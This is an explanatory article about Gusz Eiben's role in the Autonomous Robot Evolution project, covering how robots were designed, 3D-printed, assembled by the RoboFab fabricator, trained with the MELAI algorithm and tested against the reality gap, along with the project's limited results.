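# Gusz Eiben and the Autonomous Robot Evolution (ARE) project

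## What was the ARE project, and what was Eiben's part in it?

Autonomous Robot Evolution (ARE) was a research project that tried to breed physical robots. The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funded it from 2018 to 2022, and four universities took part: York, Edinburgh Napier, the University of the West of England (UWE) in Bristol, and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. The team planned for a computer to combine the digital descriptions of two successful robots into a description of a new one. A machine would build the new robot, which would learn to use its body and then face a test. Robots that did well would become parents. Gusz Eiben, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, had argued for such a system for years before the project got funding, and he was one of its five senior investigators.

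### How robots evolve

Evolutionary robotics is the design of robots through repeated variation and selection instead of directly by an engineer. Each candidate robot has a genome, or genotype, which is the data that describes it. The robot itself, whether simulated or physical, is the phenotype. It attempts a task and gets a score, called its fitness, and a program uses these scores to select parents. Mutation randomly changes some values in one parent's genome, while recombination, or crossover, combines values from the genomes of two or more parents. The cycle repeats with the offspring until the robots are good enough or time runs out.

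Almost all of this applies to problems outside robotics too. In *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, a 2015 review in *Nature*, Eiben and Smith note that only the translation from genotype to phenotype and the fitness measure depend on the problem. One of their examples is an antenna that flew on NASA's ST5 spacecraft. An evolutionary algorithm generated and tested thousands of designs for it, many with shapes that an expert would have been unlikely to draw. Unlike an antenna, a robot has to act, and its behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as its design, so the link between any one detail of the design and the final score is weak and noisy.

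Most researchers have kept the body fixed and evolved only the controller, the software that turns a robot's sensor readings into movement. Bodies are harder to evolve because they have to be built. A robot can try a new controller in a minute or so, but a new body takes hours to print and assemble. The new body may also not suit its controller, because random recombination can give a child motors that its inherited software cannot drive, even when each parent's body and software worked well together. Winfield and Timmis, in *Evolvable robot hardware*, call the evolution of hardware "the more difficult problem", and they include the question of whether the evolved robot can be built at all.

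Simulation avoids the cost of building robots but introduces the reality gap, the difference between a robot's performance in simulation and in the physical world. Simulators contain errors and simplifications. An evolutionary algorithm selects for high scores, so it tends to find designs that exploit those errors and then fail when built.

### Evolved bodies before 2018

In January 2015 Alan Winfield, a UWE roboticist and later one of Eiben's partners in ARE, wrote in Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them* that he could count the physical robots with evolved bodies on the fingers of one hand. The best known came from the Golem project of Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack, who in 2000 evolved moving machines entirely in simulation, then 3D-printed the structural parts of the winning designs and added motors.

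A few groups did build and test physical robots as part of the evolutionary process, and Eiben reviews the effort this took in *Real-World Robot Evolution* (2021). Long and colleagues built swimming robot fish to study how vertebrae evolved. They made each generation by hand, which took days to weeks, so they managed only a few. Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, in Cambridge, used a robot arm to stack and glue cubes into small moving robots, in some experiments without human help. Automatic construction of evolved robots therefore predates ARE, but only for robots with no sensors and an external computer to control them.

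### Eiben's idea

Eiben wanted to move the whole evolutionary cycle out of the computer. In *Evolution of Things* (2011), Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues set four conditions for this. First, the population consists of physical objects. Second, reproduction makes new objects and selection actually removes old ones. Third, individuals reproduce and select among themselves, in their own time and without a central program, so the population can grow or shrink. Fourth, fitness may come from a task that people set, from survival in an open-ended environment, or from both. They considered bacteria as well as robots. In later papers and interviews, Eiben describes a sequence in which evolution ran first in living matter, then in software, and would next run in hardware.

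Two years later he had a plan for the life of a single robot. Eiben, Bredeche and colleagues (2013), in *The Triangle of Life*, describe a cycle that runs from conception to conception, where one might expect birth to death. Four of the five people who would lead ARE were among the authors: Eiben, Winfield, Jon Timmis and Andy Tyrrell. The cycle has three stages:

- **Morphogenesis** starts when a new genome becomes active and ends when the body it describes is complete.
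- **Infancy** is the time in which the robot learns to control that body, which may be unlike either parent's. It ends when the robot becomes fertile, by whatever measure the experimenter picks, such as its speed, the energy it has collected or the number of its collisions.
- **Mature life** is the working period, in which the robot can also conceive offspring. Each child begins a triangle of its own, and the parent carries on.

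Infancy is the distinctive part, and Eiben later defended it by comparing the time needed to try new robots with the time needed to try new controllers. If it takes 12 hours to build a robot, 10 seconds to load a controller and one minute to run a test, building and testing a thousand robots with a single fabricator takes about 501 days, while testing a thousand controllers in one existing robot takes less than a day. So it makes sense to find out what a body can do before breeding from it or discarding it. In Eiben's 2021 version, an infant cannot reproduce until it has passed an examination, and one that fails leaves the population.

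Cheney and colleagues reverse the rule. They let a newborn reproduce at once but forbid removing it while its controller adapts to its body. This protects promising newcomers from established rivals, whereas Eiben's rule stops untested newcomers from spreading their genes through the population. An experiment to compare the two was still under way in 2021.

In 2015 Eiben gave the name EvoSphere to a complete facility with one component for each stage: a fabricator that builds the newborns, a training centre where they learn, and an arena where the adults work and reproduce. None of this existed yet. When Winfield presented the Triangle in Robohub's *The triangle of life* (2013), he called the words birth, infancy and mating metaphors for what was "at best a crude analogue". He described the paper's examples, which came from Symbrion, a European project on small robots that dock together into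 larger ones, as fragments that nobody had yet joined up.

The first attempt to join them up was the Robot Baby project in Amsterdam, for which the interviewer Emil Rijcken credits Eiben with being the first in the world to let two robots have a baby. *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (Jelisavcic, De Carlo and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment. The team, which included Eiben, started with two genomes and built the two robots by hand from printed bricks, motorised hinges and a core module with the electronics. The robots learned to walk and then mated, which meant that their genomes went to a production centre for recombination and mutation. The team built the child from the result. In the team's design, robots choose their own mates, and two become parents if each passes the other's selection threshold. The robots had no task in the arena, and the team says it simplified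 every step as far as it could. The one child showed that the cycle can be completed, but showing that robots improve through it would take many generations and real competition.

### The case for evolving robots physically

Eiben's standard example for engineers is a robot that monitors a rainforest. Its designer would have to decide whether it should have wheels, legs or both, and whether it should be small enough to slip through gaps in the vegetation or heavy enough to crush what is in its way. Nobody knows enough to decide, and the conditions change, so conventional design has no good starting point. Evolution needs only a way to make attempts and a way to score them. Eiben calls this second-order engineering, which means building a system that designs robots instead of designing the robots directly. He told Rijcken that people must still define the genetic language, the mutation and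 crossover operators, the fitness measure, the conditions for reproduction and the learning method.

The other ARE investigators came to share Eiben's idea. *Towards Autonomous Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Hart and colleagues, 2021), a chapter written jointly by the five ARE investigators, presents second-order engineering as a new paradigm in which both the software and the hardware of a robot are evolved.

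The obvious worry is that evolving robots would be too slow, since natural evolution had billions of years and wasted most of what it produced. Eiben replies that engineers need only the principles of evolution and can leave out nature's mechanisms, and he points to 40 years of success in evolutionary computing. I would not put much weight on that record here, since nearly all of it comes from software, where testing a bad candidate takes almost no time or material, unlike in hardware.

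 Eiben accepts the core of the objection: he writes that real-world evolution will not work unless it can make progress with few robots.

The scientific case for evolving robots is that biologists otherwise have only life on Earth to study. Eiben and Smith quote the biologist John Maynard Smith, who wrote in 1992 that anyone looking for generalisations about evolving systems would "have to look at artificial ones". Physical robots add the richness of real matter, which software models lack. One of Eiben's questions is whether the body or the brain matters more for intelligent behaviour. With a student and a colleague, he generated 25 bodies and 25 brains and tested all 625 pairings. Scores varied less when only the brain changed than when only the body did, so the body mattered more in that system. Because the tests ran in simulation, they support studying evolvable robots but give little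 support for building them.

Winfield puts the scientific case more modestly. *Autonomous (re)production, learning and bio-inspired robotics workshop* (Tyrrell, Hart, Winfield and colleagues, 2024) summarises a paper in which he concludes that evolutionary robotics is a weak model of evolution, though useful to biologists for generating and testing hypotheses.

Eiben distinguishes two ways of running such a system. On a breeding farm, people supervise selection as farmers do with cattle. They work in a mock-up of the target environment, stop when a good design turns up, and manufacture copies of it. In the other approach, the robots choose their own mates and the process never ends. According to *EvoSphere* (2022), a Research Outreach feature made with his team, the breeder has to repeat the whole process if the task or the environment changes, while robots that choose their own mates improve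 more slowly but keep adapting. Eiben has the second approach in mind for other planets, where nobody is at hand to supervise. In either approach, the robots can be built by an automatic fabricator or by people.

### The project as announced in 2018

ARE was planned as a breeding farm for robots. Winfield announced the project in Robohub's *Autonomous robot evolution* (2018), a few weeks after the first meeting in York, and compared its method to the way farmers have bred plants and animals for thousands of years. The investigators were Tyrrell and Timmis at York, Emma Hart at Edinburgh Napier, Winfield at UWE and Eiben in Amsterdam. They had sought support for about five years before EPSRC gave them four years of funding. Edinburgh Napier University's *Autonomous Robot Evolution*, the official record of that university's share, lists £366,412 for 1 August 2018 to 31 December 2022. Rijcken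 puts the grant to the whole consortium at two million euros.

The plan followed the Triangle of Life closely. A "birth clinic" would make small mobile robots by placing ready-made electronics, sensors and motors, the robots' "organs", in the printing area and printing over them with hot plastic. The genome would determine the shape of the body and the type, number and position of its organs. Each new robot would train in a nursery and then be tested for fitness in a mock nuclear plant. The next generation would come from the genomes of the fittest robots.

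Because real robots are slow and expensive to evolve, a second population would evolve in simulation at the same time. Software called the "ecosystem manager" would let real and virtual robots mate, and their child could be born in either world or in both. The teams expected the simulation to find good features quickly and the real robots to contribute genes that had worked in physical tests. Measurements from the real robots would also help correct the simulator. By using an ecosystem manager, ARE departed from Eiben's 2011 conditions, which had ruled out central control of reproduction and selection.

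The work fell into five packages:

| Work package | Led by |
|---|---|
| 1. Evolution | York |
| 2. Physical environment | UWE |
| 3. Virtual environment | York |
| 4. Ecosystem manager | Edinburgh Napier |
| 5. Integration and demonstration | UWE |

The University of York's project page, *Autonomous Robot Evolution*, describes a long-term vision of whole ecosystems of robots that work without direct human oversight. The breakthrough the project itself aimed for was a facility in which robots reproduce and a colony evolves in real time to perform tasks set by users. Eiben doubted that even this was within reach. He told Rijcken that it was typical of such visionary projects that "we will not make it", but that with another four years of funding the team would know how to make it work.

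### Eiben's role

Amsterdam led none of the five work packages. Eiben mostly contributed ideas and helped run the project. The contribution statements in ARE's papers list him under conceptualization, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition. He was also a special visiting professor at York.

Colleagues did most of the hardware and software work. *The ARE Robot Fabricator* (Hale, Buchanan and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the project's robot fabricator, has twelve authors, with Eiben sixth. The machine stood in Bristol. Amsterdam did contribute to the work, since Matteo De Carlo, who had worked on the Robot Baby project, is also an author.

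Eiben's group had its own prototype EvoSphere in Amsterdam, which is easy to confuse with ARE's equipment. Open Access Government's *Robot evolution* (2022), a commercial profile of the group, describes a birth clinic with 3D printers and prefabricated components, a nursery where overhead cameras track new robots as they learn, and a large arena for adult robots.

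## How does the ARE system design, build and train a robot?

An ARE robot begins as a small neural network, which serves as its genome. Given the coordinates of a point in space, the network outputs numbers that determine what belongs there, so a program can work out the whole body by querying it point by point. K. O. Stanley introduced networks of this kind in 2007 as compositional pattern-producing networks, or CPPNs.

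### From genome to body plan

The program works on a three-dimensional grid of cells. Le Goff, Buchanan and colleagues (2021), in *Morpho-evolution with learning using a controller archive as an inheritance mechanism*, use a network with four inputs and five outputs. The inputs are a cell's three coordinates and its distance from the centre of the grid. One output governs plastic, and the other four govern the organs that evolution can place: wheels, joints, sensors and castors. Decoding takes four steps:

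1. The program queries every cell and fills it with plastic if the skeleton output calls for it.
2. A repair routine makes the skeleton printable. It leaves a single connected piece, attached to the base that will hold the robot's head, and deals with overhangs that the printer cannot make.
3. The program queries the cells on the skeleton's surface for organs. The organ with the highest output gets the place.
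4. A second repair routine removes organs that collide.

Wherever a joint appears, the program adds a 4 cm block of plastic on its far side and queries the network again at the block's faces, so a limb can carry its own organs.

The NEAT algorithm varies the structure of the network and the strengths of its connections. Because one network generates the whole body, a single mutation can change many parts of the robot at once.

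*Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) compares repairing unbuildable robots with the simpler policy of giving them the lowest possible score. That policy removed so many robots that whole lines of descent died out, and a few survivors took over the population. Repair keeps those lines going but weakens the link between genome and body. A small mutation may now change nothing, because the repair routine undoes it, or it may change a great deal. Both effects make it harder to improve a good robot slightly.

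### Printed skeletons and ready-made organs

Most groups that evolve physical robots build them entirely from standard modules, which are easy to assemble but fit together in a limited number of ways. 3D printing allows far more freedom of shape, but an affordable printer cannot make motors, batteries or electronics. In *Hardware Design for Autonomous Robot Evolution*, Hale, Angus and colleagues therefore combine a skeleton, printed new for each robot, with hand-designed organs that return to stock when the team takes the robot apart. Angus and colleagues compare this with mammals, which vary greatly in shape and size but have much the same organs.

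| Organ | What it contains | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Raspberry Pi computer, battery, eight cable sockets | Runs the controller and powers the other organs; each robot has exactly one |
| Wheel | Motor and speed control | Drives the robot along the floor |
| Joint | Servo motor with a clip on each side | Swings one part of the body against another |
| Sensor | Laser rangefinder and infrared detector | Measures the distance to the nearest obstacle and detects a beacon |
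| Castor | Free-rolling ball, no electronics | Reduces friction with the floor |

Two joints in a row with a rubber-tipped foot make a leg.

Small details of an organ's design can unintentionally bias evolution. In an early simulation that should have used every type of organ equally often, Hale and colleagues noticed that wheels were scarce. The clip sat at a right angle to the wheel, so the wheel often collided with the skeleton and the program discarded it. After they aligned the clip with the wheel, wheels became more common.

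### Assembly in RoboFab

ARE's fabricator, RoboFab, prints the skeleton first and clips the organs on afterwards, instead of printing over them as the team had planned in 2018. It has two 3D printers, a bank where every part sits in a known position, a robot arm, and a fixture that holds and turns the robot during assembly. The arm has no camera or other feedback, so each part must be exactly where the program specifies.

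Printing the skeleton takes hours, while clipping on the organs takes only minutes. When the skeleton is ready but still stuck to the printer, the arm inserts the head into it. Spring-loaded levers lock the head in place, and the arm uses it as a handle to pull the skeleton free. The arm then sets the robot on the fixture, where electromagnets grip metal plates under the head. Next it clips each organ onto a mounting point printed into the skeleton. Finally it pulls a coiled cable out of each organ and plugs it into the head, which receives the controller wirelessly.

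The cables are ordinary four-conductor headphone cables, with two conductors for power and two for data. The plug works at any rotation, and its tapered tip helps it go in even if the arm is slightly misplaced. The team first used straight cables, but they tangled and got in the way of later connections.

Limbs are harder to assemble. Each clip between the head and the end of a limb adds some wobble, and after several clips the arm can no longer locate the next mounting point. Hale and colleagues therefore build the limb separately, starting from its tip, so that the arm always attaches a new part to one that a fixture holds firmly. The arm then clips the whole limb to the body. They demonstrated this with a one-joint limb.

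RoboFab reached this level of automation in stages. With Hale and colleagues' 2019 prototype, people still carried the skeleton from the printer to the assembly area and fitted the wheels by hand.

### Why a newborn robot has to learn

A controller from an earlier robot rarely suits a new body, so the Triangle of Life includes an infancy stage in which the new robot learns to control its body. *If it evolves it needs to learn* (Eiben and Hart, 2020) argues that robots whose bodies evolve need this learning stage.

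In ARE, a parent's controller may not fit its child's body at all. The controller is a small neural network with a short-term memory. It has two inputs for each sensor, one output to set each wheel's speed, and one output to set the rate at which each joint swings. A robot with two wheels and one sensor needs two inputs and two outputs. If its child has a third wheel, the parent's controller has no output to drive it. Le Goff and colleagues left direct inheritance out of their experiments because parent and child would so seldom have the same number and type of organs.

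In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (Luo, Stuurman et al., 2021), Eiben's group in Amsterdam measured what learning adds. They simulated robots made of standard blocks and hinges that had to move towards targets in three directions. In one version of the experiment, a newborn robot's fitness came from the controller it had inherited. In the other, the newborn tested 100 controllers, starting with the inherited one, and its fitness came from the best.

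After 150,000 tests each, evolution alone had gone through 50,000 bodies, and evolution with learning had gone through 500. Average fitness was slightly higher without learning, but the best robots were much better with it. Eiben's case for infancy rests on this kind of reduction in the number of bodies. Comparing the runs by generation is less fair because it makes learning look better than it was. The first generation with learning matched the average fitness that evolution alone took 30 generations to reach, but it used 30,000 tests, more than evolution alone used in all 30 generations.

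Learning acted only on the controllers, but it also affected which bodies evolved. The fittest robots had more blocks and limbs when they could learn. The gain from learning grew over the generations, so evolution was favouring bodies that made learning more effective.

ARE's robots vary more than these. In *Evaluation of Frameworks That Combine Evolution and Learning to Design Robots*, Li, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) found that learning improved such robots' performance only if offspring inherited the learned controller. *Integrating Sample Inheritance into Bayesian Optimization for Evolutionary Robotics* (2026), a later simulation study, suggests why. Robots with only 30 tests each did little better by learning from scratch than by trying controllers at random. They needed either more tests or to start with what earlier robots had learned.

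### MELAI: evolution outside, learning inside

ARE's algorithm, MELAI (morpho-evolution with learning using archive inheritance), provides that head start. An outer search evolves bodies. For each body, an inner search looks for a good controller, and the best score it finds becomes the body's fitness.

The inner search, NIP-ES, treats a controller as a list of numbers, namely the strengths of the network's connections. It draws a batch of ten such lists from a bell-shaped distribution, tests them, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones before it draws again. The danger is that it settles too early on a mediocre way of moving. To counter this, NIP-ES scores each controller by

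F = ηS + (1 − η)r

where r is performance on the task and S is novelty, which measures how far the robot's final position lies from those of the 15 most similar attempts. The weight η starts at 1, so at first only novelty counts. It falls by 0.05 with each batch, and after 20 batches only the task counts. If the scores stop improving or all the robots end up in much the same place, the search restarts with batches twice as large. Twenty batches of ten make 200 tests, which Le Goff and colleagues consider the minimum for NIP-ES to work fully. If a robot has not moved after 50 tests, the algorithm gives up on it.

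The archive stores the best controller found so far for each type of robot, defined only by its number of sensors, wheels and joints. A new robot with one sensor, two wheels and no joints starts from the best controller of any earlier robot with those numbers, whether or not the two are related. NIP-ES centres its first batch on that controller. If the archive has none for that type, learning starts from random values.

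This might not work, because robots of the same type can have very different shapes and have their wheels in different places. Le Goff and colleagues tested it in simulation, running each experiment 20 times. In an exploration task on a floor of 64 zones, the best robots visited 26 to 28 zones with the archive and 22 to 24 without it. In an open arena where the robot had to find a beacon, MELAI reached the target in about four generations instead of six. In a third environment, the escape room, the archive made little difference to the final result.

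According to the paper's abstract, the archive increases both the speed and the magnitude of learning. The claim about magnitude is doubtful, because the improvement from a robot's first score to its best stayed constant over the generations, with or without the archive. The archive instead raised the scores at which newborn robots started.

Learning made a much larger difference than the archive. When the team replaced NIP-ES with random sampling of controllers, the best robots visited only eight or nine zones. But learning also biased the choice of bodies. Most of the winners had three to five wheels and no joints, partly because the floors were flat and partly because wheeled robots are easy to control. A promising body with legs may lose to a simpler one because it needs longer to learn than its learning budget allows.

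### Joining simulation to hardware

MELAI still needs far too many tests to run on physical robots alone. In the beacon task, it needed about 15,000, spread over 100 bodies. *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics* (Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues, 2024) describes ARE's compromise, which is to build a few robots and keep the rest in simulation.

Each round begins with ten separate simulated populations, called islands. In the first round, each island starts with 25 random robots and stops once it has produced 50 designs, for a total of 500. The islands run a version of MELAI that does not wait for a whole generation to finish. *An Investigation of the Factors Influencing Evolutionary Dynamics in the Joint Evolution* (2024) describes such a version, in which a robot can become a parent as soon as it has finished learning. Tournaments among four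 randomly chosen robots determine which ones mate, and each new robot has two parents.

From the 500 designs, the program picks five that combine high fitness with unusual bodies, and RoboFab builds them. In ARE's experiment, the robots had to visit as many as they could of the 64 tiles in an arena about two metres square, with barriers across it. Each robot went through 100 trials:

- It made 10 runs with the controller of its digital twin, the simulated version of the same robot. These runs measure its reality gap.
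- It then tried 80 other controllers, which the program drew at random from the neighbourhood of the simulated one.
- It repeated the best of those 80 another 10 times, and the average of these runs became its fitness.

The repeats matter because the best of 80 single runs may have scored well by luck. The middle stage is a much cruder form of learning than NIP-ES, because all 80 controllers are variations on the same starting point and a good early result does not guide later attempts. In a separate comparison of six robots, Buchanan and colleagues sampled 100 controllers instead of 80.

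The program next ranks the five robots by fitness and by evolvability, which here means how much a genome's offspring would vary. It measures evolvability by mutating the genome 100 times, decoding each mutant into a body plan without building it, and calculating how far, on average, the placement of parts differs from the original. A robot with a good fitness score would still be a poor founder if mutations barely changed its body plan, since its descendants would all look alike.

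The top robot seeds four of the ten islands in the next round, the second seeds three, the third two, the fourth one and the fifth none. ARE ran four such rounds, for a total of 2,000 simulated designs and 20 physical robots.

In the long-term plan, a population would keep evolving in hardware for some time before returning to simulation. In the loop that ARE ran, trials of the physical robots determine which genomes go into the next round of simulated evolution. Each new island starts with mutated copies of a single built robot, whose simulated descendants recombine only with others on the same island. The published loop therefore produces no child of two physical robots, unlike the Robot Baby project and contrary to the 2018 plan.

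## What did the experiments show, and how much human help was still needed?

ARE got its fabricator working and ran one experiment that linked simulated and physical evolution, with 20 physical robots. People still had to watch the fabricator, and the experiment was too small to show that the robots improved through evolution.

### How reliable and how fast was RoboFab?

Buchanan and colleagues report on 20 assemblies, of which RoboFab completed 11. Four of the nine failures were gripping faults, mostly because a person had put a part slightly out of place and the arm, which has no camera, could not correct for it. In three others, a cable did not connect properly to its socket. The remaining two were a fault in the assembly fixture and a break in communication between the computer and the gripper.

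Each step depends on the one before, so a single missed part can spoil everything that follows. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that a person has to monitor the process, at least in the early stages of development, and would have to even if the arm had a camera.

The Cambridge team that glued cubes into small robots in 2015 claimed a 95% success rate. Its task was much easier than ARE's, since its robots were stacks of a few cubes with no sensors to plug in. A later system called EMERGE uses a camera to read a tag on each module, and magnets then align the modules. That would be hard to copy in ARE, where every skeleton has a new shape and carries no tags.

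Printing a skeleton took 4 hours 3 minutes on average, and the printer then had to cool for about 25 minutes before the arm could remove the skeleton. Attaching the organs and cables took three to six minutes. Printing is already fast for the field, where the Golem project's parts took up to 20 hours. It is fast because the printer uses a wide nozzle and thick layers, which leave a rougher surface.

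Buchanan and colleagues expect one RoboFab with one printer to make about ten robots a week during working hours. They estimate the time for larger numbers as follows:

| Equipment | 20 robots | 100 robots | 200 robots | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RoboFab, one printer | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 5 months | 23 months |
| One RoboFab, three printers | 1 week | 4 weeks | 7 weeks | 9 months |
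| Two RoboFabs, three printers each | 4 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 months |

These figures assume that nothing goes wrong. Eiben's estimate of 501 days for a thousand robots assumed 12 hours per robot and a fabricator that never stops. The real machine builds a robot in less than half that time, but it would take longer to build a thousand because it runs only during working hours.

Building a hundred robots, the number in one Cambridge run, is feasible on this schedule. But Buchanan and colleagues expect harder tasks or repeated runs to need orders of magnitude more robots. They suggest making the robots smaller, reusing printed pieces and sharing the work among several institutions. Other manufacturing methods have drawbacks too. For example, laser cutting would make automatic assembly harder, and machining would waste material and restrict the possible shapes.

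### Did the robots improve?

The experiment ran for four hardware generations of five robots each. Buchanan and colleagues plotted how well the robots did with controllers copied from their digital twins, before any real-world learning. Scores rose clearly from the first generation to the second, then fell in the third. The team also ranked the robots in each generation from worst to best and saw an upward trend at every rank, which they took as a sign that overall quality was improving.

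These two findings are hard to reconcile, because the average could not have fallen if the robots at every rank had improved at every step. At most, the upward trend holds across the four generations as a whole, with a dip along the way.

Selection used fitness after learning, together with evolvability, rather than the plotted scores. A robot that did badly with its simulated controller but learned well could therefore still become a founder of the next round. Buchanan and colleagues suggest that the dip may have occurred because simulated evolution moved towards robots that transferred poorly to hardware but were good learners. They would need more data to tell this apart from chance.

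With five robots per generation, one unusually good or bad robot can noticeably shift the average. It can also steer the search, because the top-ranked robot seeds four of the next ten simulated populations. The team reports one run on one task and no control run, such as one where the physical results had no influence on selection. Even if the average rose steadily, it would therefore be unclear how much the hardware tests had contributed. Buchanan and colleagues call the results preliminary and ask for more generations and a second task.

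The Cambridge experiment is better evidence that selection among physical robots can work. Performance improved over ten generations of ten robots each. Whether selection can also work for robots as complex as ARE's is still unknown.

### Each robot has its own reality gap

The usual remedies for the reality gap assume a fixed body that engineers can match the simulator to, but in ARE the body keeps changing, and the gap changes with it. Buchanan and colleagues show this with six evolved robots, chosen for their different combinations of parts. In simulation the six did about equally well, with scores from 0.21 to 0.28, or roughly 14 to 18 of the 64 floor tiles. That is enough to get from the starting corner to one other corner.

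In the real arena, the robots with legs did better on average than those with wheels. Wheels caught on the small gaps and ridges between the floor tiles. This happened in much the same way on every run, so each wheeled robot's scores varied little. The legged robots handled the ridges better, but their scores varied more from run to run.

All six robots improved after trying 100 variations of their simulated controllers, and the wheeled robots appeared to gain the most. The kind of body that evolves can therefore depend on whether robots are selected before learning, which would probably favour legs, or after it, which would probably favour wheels.

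Buchanan and colleagues list two other possible measures: the size of a robot's reality gap and the amount it gains from learning. Either could mislead if used alone, because a robot that is equally bad in simulation and in reality has a small gap, and a robot that starts badly has the most room to improve. Selecting for a small reality gap also means building more robots, while selecting for learning means testing each one for longer.

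Tests of six hand-picked robots showed that the gap between simulation and reality differs from one body to another, but they don't establish that legs generally transfer better than wheels, because the ridges were peculiar to this floor.

### Why so many robots were flat rings

An evolutionary algorithm can generate designs for many robots that nobody can build. Angus and colleagues use the term *viable phenotype space* for the evolvable robots that a team can build and reliably test in hardware. Unbuildable designs are a separate problem from the reality gap, because a more accurate simulator would narrow that gap without making those designs buildable.

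The team had chosen 3D printing to give evolution a wide range of shapes. Yet evolution kept producing flat, ring-shaped robots with organs around the edge. Angus and colleagues trace this to several decisions that each made sense at the time:

- Every skeleton includes a ring around the head, so that there is always somewhere to attach organs.
- The printer's build plate is 280 mm square, and the base for the head takes up about 130 mm in the middle. This leaves a margin of only 75 mm, and each mounting point for an organ measures 20 by 38 mm.
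- The arm works from above, so the space over the head and over every mounting point must stay empty.
- The printer builds upwards from a flat plate, so the underside of the robot is always flat.

The skeleton could still grow upwards, but height is of little use to a robot that drives on the ground. The flat underside is a serious limitation, because the shape of the underside determines how the body clears obstacles and how wheels and legs meet the floor. Printing the skeleton on its side would free the underside, but the arm could not then insert the head from above.

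One robot had two wheels on one side and four castors on the other, and it drove in a straight line only because the castors caught in the gaps between tiles. Another had a wedge-shaped skeleton that nudged it around the corners of obstacles, so it didn't need to sense them. Angus and colleagues count the wedge as one of the rare cases in which evolution found a useful new skeleton.

The team filtered out unbuildable designs or repaired them, but both methods harmed the search. Filtering reduced the variety of robots, and repair made good robots hard to refine. An alternative is a genome that can describe only buildable robots. The Cambridge team came close by using a list of assembly steps as its genome, and 96% of its 500 robots were feasible. But such genomes work best with simple building blocks, which allow fewer shapes.

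### Why a leg could have only two joints

Limits on electrical power ruled out many more bodies. Simulated motors can have unlimited power, but in a real robot every cable loses some voltage. If the voltage at an organ drops too far, even briefly, its microcontroller resets and the robot malfunctions. ARE's organs need 5 V and the head supplies 7.2 V, so the team allowed for a loss of 2 V.

In a leg with two joints, one cable runs from the head to the inner joint, and another runs from there to the outer joint. Each cable has a resistance of about 1 ohm, so it loses about 1 V for every ampere. If the inner joint draws 1.0 A and the outer joint 0.5 A, the first cable carries the current for both, 1.5 A, and loses 1.5 V. The second carries 0.5 A and loses 0.5 V, so together they use up the whole 2 V.

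For cables of resistance R and joints that draw currents I₁ (inner) and I₂ (outer), the total loss is

V = R(I₁ + I₂) + RI₂ = R(I₁ + 2I₂)

The outer joint's current passes through both cables, so it counts twice toward the voltage loss. Each joint's motor can draw up to 1.25 A, but the outer one can never have that much, because that current alone would cause a loss of 2.5 V. The team therefore limited each leg to two joints, which excluded snake-like robots. It also fitted each joint with an adjustable current limiter, so a robot could have more motors if some were weaker.

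Earlier decisions had made the problem worse. The headphone cables that suited the robot arm have unusually high resistance. The team also chose a 6 V nickel-metal hydride battery over a lithium one, partly because it hoped robots would one day run unattended and perhaps recharge themselves. Angus and colleagues give this as an example of how designing for ambitious goals can hinder realistic ones.

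The paper is, in its authors' words, "not a presentation of a successful system for others to replicate" but a discussion of lessons learned. All five ARE investigators, including Eiben, co-wrote it.

### The results against the plan

ARE built some version of most of what it announced in 2018, though usually a much simpler one:

| Planned in 2018 | Reported by 2024 |
|---|---|
| A birth clinic that builds robots without human help | RoboFab completed 11 of 20 assemblies, and a person had to watch it |
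| A nursery where new robots learn | Each robot tried 80 random variations of its digital twin's controller |
| Fitness tests in a mock nuclear plant | Exploration of a small tiled arena with barriers |
| Real and virtual robots that mate with each other | Physical robots seeded new simulated populations, but no two physical robots had a child |

Eiben set out the main obstacles in his 2021 review, while the project was still running. One was that evolved robots were too simple to be useful. Most had no sensors, so their controllers could not respond to their surroundings. ARE made real progress on this problem because its robots carry sensors and a computer and can adjust their movements to what they sense. Eiben also wanted robots to evolve for several practical skills, such as following objects, grasping them and crossing different terrain, but the published hardware experiment tested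 only exploration.

Another obstacle was that evolution needs many robots. Eiben proposed building fewer by filtering out bad genomes first, but two years later he and his ARE colleagues reported that such filtering harms diversity. He also proposed relying more on learning and combining real and simulated populations. ARE tried both, but its hardware experiment was too short to show how many robots these methods save.

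He also called for automatic evaluation, because robots that people must test and score are hardly easier to evolve than robots that people must build. In 2021 he knew of no working training facility for newborn robots, but he expected fabricators and training facilities to be integrated with a test arena within five to ten years.

### Where the field stands in 2025 and 2026

Since ARE ended, its members have worked mostly in simulation. In *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity*, Le Goff, Smith and Hart (2026) still use ARE's organs and its limit of eight per robot, but they build no physical robots. They replace the neural network that shaped ARE's skeletons with a short formula for rounded and box-like solids. Their algorithm also keeps the best robot of every type it finds, instead of only the best overall. On a flat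 floor, a run of 10,000 designs yielded about 3,900 distinct types of robot, compared with about 480 for the older method, but the best robots explored no more of the arena than the older method's best. The result suggests that ARE's genome, as well as its hardware, had narrowed the range of bodies.

Eiben's group in Amsterdam has continued to build some robots. In *Size Matters* (2025), Stork, de Regt and colleagues used simulation to evolve modular robots with bones of variable length, then built one to compare it with its digital twin. *Real Robot Reproduction* (2025), a doctoral thesis that Eiben supervised, includes a proof of concept for evolving robots in the real world.

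Elsewhere, the strongest results come from teams that evolve robots in simulation and build only the best designs. Northwestern University's *evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026) describes robots made of modular legs. Sam Kriegman's team built the best three-, four- and five-legged ones, which ran over gravel, mud and tree roots without retraining.

Kriegman's group has since moved on to robots that handle objects. In *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evolve hand-like machines with up to five appendages and no preset finger arrangement. Their software grows each body one part at a time and blocks invalid steps, much like the genomes that Angus and colleagues had considered as an alternative to filtering and repair. It then turns the design into printable parts with cavities for the motors, and rejects any body that the motors do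 not fit.

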